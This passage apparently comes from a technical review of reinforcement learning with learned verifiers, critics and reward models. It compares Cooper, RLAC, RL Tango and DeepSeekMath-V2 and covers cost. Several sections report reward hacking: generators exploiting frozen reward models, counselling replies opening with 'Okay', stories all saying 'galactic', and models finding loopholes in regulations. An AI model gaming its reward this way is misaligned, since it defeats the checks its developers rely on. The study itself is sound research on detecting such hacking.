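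The reference programs come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the same model the generator starts from in the HumanEval results below. Wu and colleagues keep only the programs that pass the dataset's original tests. These references stay fixed during training, but they may share mistakes with the generator, which the comparison would then miss. An error in a reference program can also make a correct solution fail.

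### Comparisons with a frozen verifier

The table compares Cooper and RLAC with versions whose verifier or critic stayed frozen. For Cooper, it gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For RLAC, it gives both the share of a biography's claims that are true and the accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

| System and measure | Before training | Frozen | Updated |
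|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Cooper, Llama-3.2-1B | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| RLAC, true claims | 61.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| RLAC, HumanEval | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.3% |

In Cooper, only the runs with a frozen reward model collapsed. Accuracy on MATH500 fell suddenly around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. When training also updated the reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9% for the frozen Qwen run, but its five scores average 29.2%.

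Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the classifier closes loopholes as the generator finds them. They report that the classifier's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training. This shows that the updates did no damage, but not that they closed loopholes, because a frozen classifier's accuracy would also stay the same. Measuring the classifier's false positives on the generator's current solutions would test their explanation directly.

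Cooper beat the rule-based program alone by only half a point on each model. When a program can check answers against a reference, updating the classifier mainly fixed a problem that using a learned verifier had created.

In RLAC, the generator trained with a frozen critic made a slightly higher share of true claims than the one trained with an updated critic, but partly because it wrote less. The biographies averaged 19.6 true and 12.1 false claims before training, 17.8 true and 3.8 false after training with the frozen critic, and 21.6 true and 4.8 false after training with the updated one.

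By the end of the run, the frozen critic was nearly useless. About 81% of its objections were to true claims, compared with about 60% for the updated critic. Roughly 18% of all the generator's claims in the frozen-critic run were false, so objecting to claims at random would have been right about as often as the frozen critic, which was right 19% of the time. The generators made errors at almost the same rate in both runs, so the difference between the critics can't be due to the frozen one having fewer errors to find.

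On programs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The benefit to the generator is less certain, since the difference on HumanEval is only two problems. When Wu and colleagues replaced the reference programs with ones written by GPT-4o, RLAC with an updated critic scored 92.1%, the same as with the frozen critic in the original run.

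*RL Tango* made the comparison on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 steps. It improved as $\alpha$ shifted the reward towards the answer check, but finished below plain GRPO. The frozen verifier misjudged reasoning steps from the start, so the run shows how a weak verifier harms training but gives little evidence about exploitation or staleness. When the generator was frozen instead, the verifier soon stopped improving.

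*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a frozen verifier becomes stale. During training on test problems, the verifier's combined rate of false positives and false negatives rose when it was frozen and fell when both roles were updated. Updating both also gave the best results on all five benchmarks.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: separate phases and inherited weights

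DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, trains its verifier and generator separately but passes weights between them. In each round, the verifier trains first. The generator then starts as a copy of the verifier and trains to write proofs, with the verifier's scores as its main reward. Before the next round, the researchers merge both abilities into one model by rejection fine-tuning, sampling many outputs and training on the ones that pass a quality check. The next verifier starts from the merged model.

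Within a phase, generator updates can't change the verifier that supplies the reward, and the gradients of the two objectives don't conflict in the same update. Training the generator on proofs may still reduce its ability to judge them, which the merging step then has to restore. Copying the verifier into the generator also copies any blind spots the verifier has at that point.

The first verifier learned from scores that mathematicians had given to whole proofs. It wrote an analysis listing the flaws it found, then gave its own score. If the output had the right format, its reward $R_{\text{score}}$ depended only on how close the two scores were. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the mathematicians score it 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a sound induction step and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward. Because the labels covered only scores,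 training did not penalize invented flaws, which mislead a proof generator that revises its work in response to criticism.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a check on the analysis itself, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws were real and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades, and its grade $R_{\text{meta}}$ became a factor in the verifier's reward:

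$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

An analysis that gave the right score but invented a flaw could now earn no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate. But the 0.96 is the meta-verifier's grade, and the verifier had been rewarded in training for high grades from that same meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from exploiting it. New grades from experts would be better evidence that invented flaws had become rarer.

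The improved verifier also trained on the expert-graded analyses, so it could carry out both checks. This allowed the researchers to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verifications judge whether the flaw is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
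4. If no analysis finds a flaw that survives the check, the label is 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to human experts or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. It works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and because repeated attempts find flaws that a single attempt misses. If each analysis independently had a 20% chance of catching a given flaw, all 16 would miss it 2.8% of the time ($0.8^{16}$).

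Repeating the check doesn't help if the verifier misses a proof's flaw every time. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that in quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, which suggests that such cases were uncommon at that stage. But the risk grows as generators learn to write proofs whose errors are harder to find, and the procedure is meant to label those proofs.

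DeepSeekMath-V2's final verifier graded the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, as well as the experiment on 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems in which repeated self-correction improved the proofs. These scores are less independent than the human-graded ones, because a verifier from the same training process might give higher scores to proofs in its own generator's style. Human experts graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench and its competition results. It solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solved four and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam.

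The expert scores are strong evidence that the whole system could write correct proofs. They don't show how much the repeated verifier training contributed, because the experiments didn't include a run with the verifier frozen after the first round. For the competitions, the system also used a lot of compute on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof.

### Whether hacking ends or moves

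Work from 2026 on reward models for open-ended tasks suggests that retraining removes known hacks but leaves others to be found. A preference reward model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a preference reward model trained on about 30,000 judgements by clinical psychologists to train a 35-billion-parameter model for counselling conversations.

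When the reward model was frozen, the score it gave rose throughout 200 training steps. The score on MindEval, a separate benchmark for mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

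Baldo and colleagues then retrained the counselling reward model on about 15,000 new pairs of responses. In each pair, the good response showed none of the 20 bad habits they had identified, and the other showed at least one. When they trained a new generator against this reward model, its reward again rose while its MindEval score rose and then fell, though the bad habits it picked up were mostly different.

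The reward model's accuracy on its test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and so did not reveal that the new model was also easy to exploit. The way the pairs were chosen may have contributed to this weakness. The good responses had to score in the top quarter according to the old reward model, so the new pairs could pass on any of its biases that were not on the list of 20.

This was a single refresh followed by a new training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends refreshing the reward model every 2,000 steps with newly labelled outputs from the current policy, but reports no experiment to support this. In the counselling run, quality was falling within 200 steps. Step counts from different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but a developer would need to choose the interval by watching outside measures of quality rather than by following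 a fixed schedule.

Baldo and colleagues' alternative keeps the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for suspicious patterns among those that earned high rewards, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. With this method, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

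The decline was smaller but did not disappear. The method can also act on a habit only after it has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as before until a penalty was added for them. Penalties also improved results with the retrained reward model, so the two approaches can be combined.

Adversarial training is meant to expose errors the verifier would miss before the generator exploits them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model turns correct reasoning steps into subtly wrong ones, and a reward model is trained to detect them. As in Cooper, the inserted errors come with labels, but they may differ from those a generator would find while optimizing for reward.

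*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy called the Hacker to search for ways to exploit a frozen reward model. An Auditor learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal activity, and later training reduces the reward for responses that the Auditor identifies as likely exploits. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others.

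*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested adversarially trained reward models in full training runs with Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies drifted less from their starting point than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and a language model judge preferred their responses. This is good evidence that hacking decreased, but not that it ended, since the judge could share some of the reward model's preferences.

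Errors may also keep appearing throughout training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment in which models search regulations for loopholes, and each loophole is closed once a model finds it. With invented regulations containing planted loopholes, the models soon stopped finding new ones. With real historical regulations, reinforcement learning kept adapting. A test with a few planted flaws can therefore make a repaired reward model look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and the evaluator can also adapt to each other and settle on a form of hacking that is harder to see.

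Cooper is the main counterexample, since its generator showed no sign of reward hacking after many updates. However, its verifier could compare every solution with a reference answer, which left few ways to be wrong. No one can write a reference answer for a counselling reply, so a reward model for that task can be wrong in far more ways.

### What separate models cost

Training the verifier alongside the generator most clearly requires more memory. Training with the Adam optimiser typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, before counting the text being processed. A frozen verifier of the same size adds about 14 gigabytes, because it stores only its weights, at two bytes each. A verifier that is also trained adds another 112 gigabytes. A shared model needs only the original 112, and small adapters on a frozen base need much less. A smaller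 verifier, like Cooper's, also reduces memory use, and a developer who trains the models in turn can move the idle model's data out of the processors' memory.

Compute depends more on how much text the verifier generates than on whether it has its own weights. In a round of RL Tango, each of the three generator updates uses five solutions and five written judgements per problem, and the verifier update uses one solution and five judgements. The total is 36 outputs, compared with 15 for three updates of plain GRPO. *RL Tango* reports that the method matched 200 steps of GRPO in 60 steps. If those are generator steps and the verifier's warm-up used the same batches, RL Tango generated about 960 outputs per problem in a batch and GRPO generated 1,000, so the saving is small. RL Tango later reached higher accuracy, but the comparison does not include a GRPO run with equal compute.

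Separating the models doesn't change this count much, because a shared model also has to write judgements. But with separate models, learning to judge can no longer directly improve solving. DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps some of that benefit by copying weights between phases, and it ends with a single model that can both solve and judge.

Using a separate verifier does not reduce the labeling required, since a verifier that shares the generator's weights could learn from the same labels. RL Tango and Cooper use reference answers, which take little extra work once a dataset includes them. DeepSeekMath-V2 needed experts to grade both proofs and analyses before it could label proofs automatically. RLAC has to run its validator for each check, but it needs fewer checks than methods that examine everything. In training an 8-billion-parameter model to write eight-sentence biographies, it made 76,800 validator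 calls, while a method that checked every claim made 438,949 and produced a slightly lower share of true claims. The checks have to be accurate. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of true claims ended at 60.7%, slightly below its starting value.
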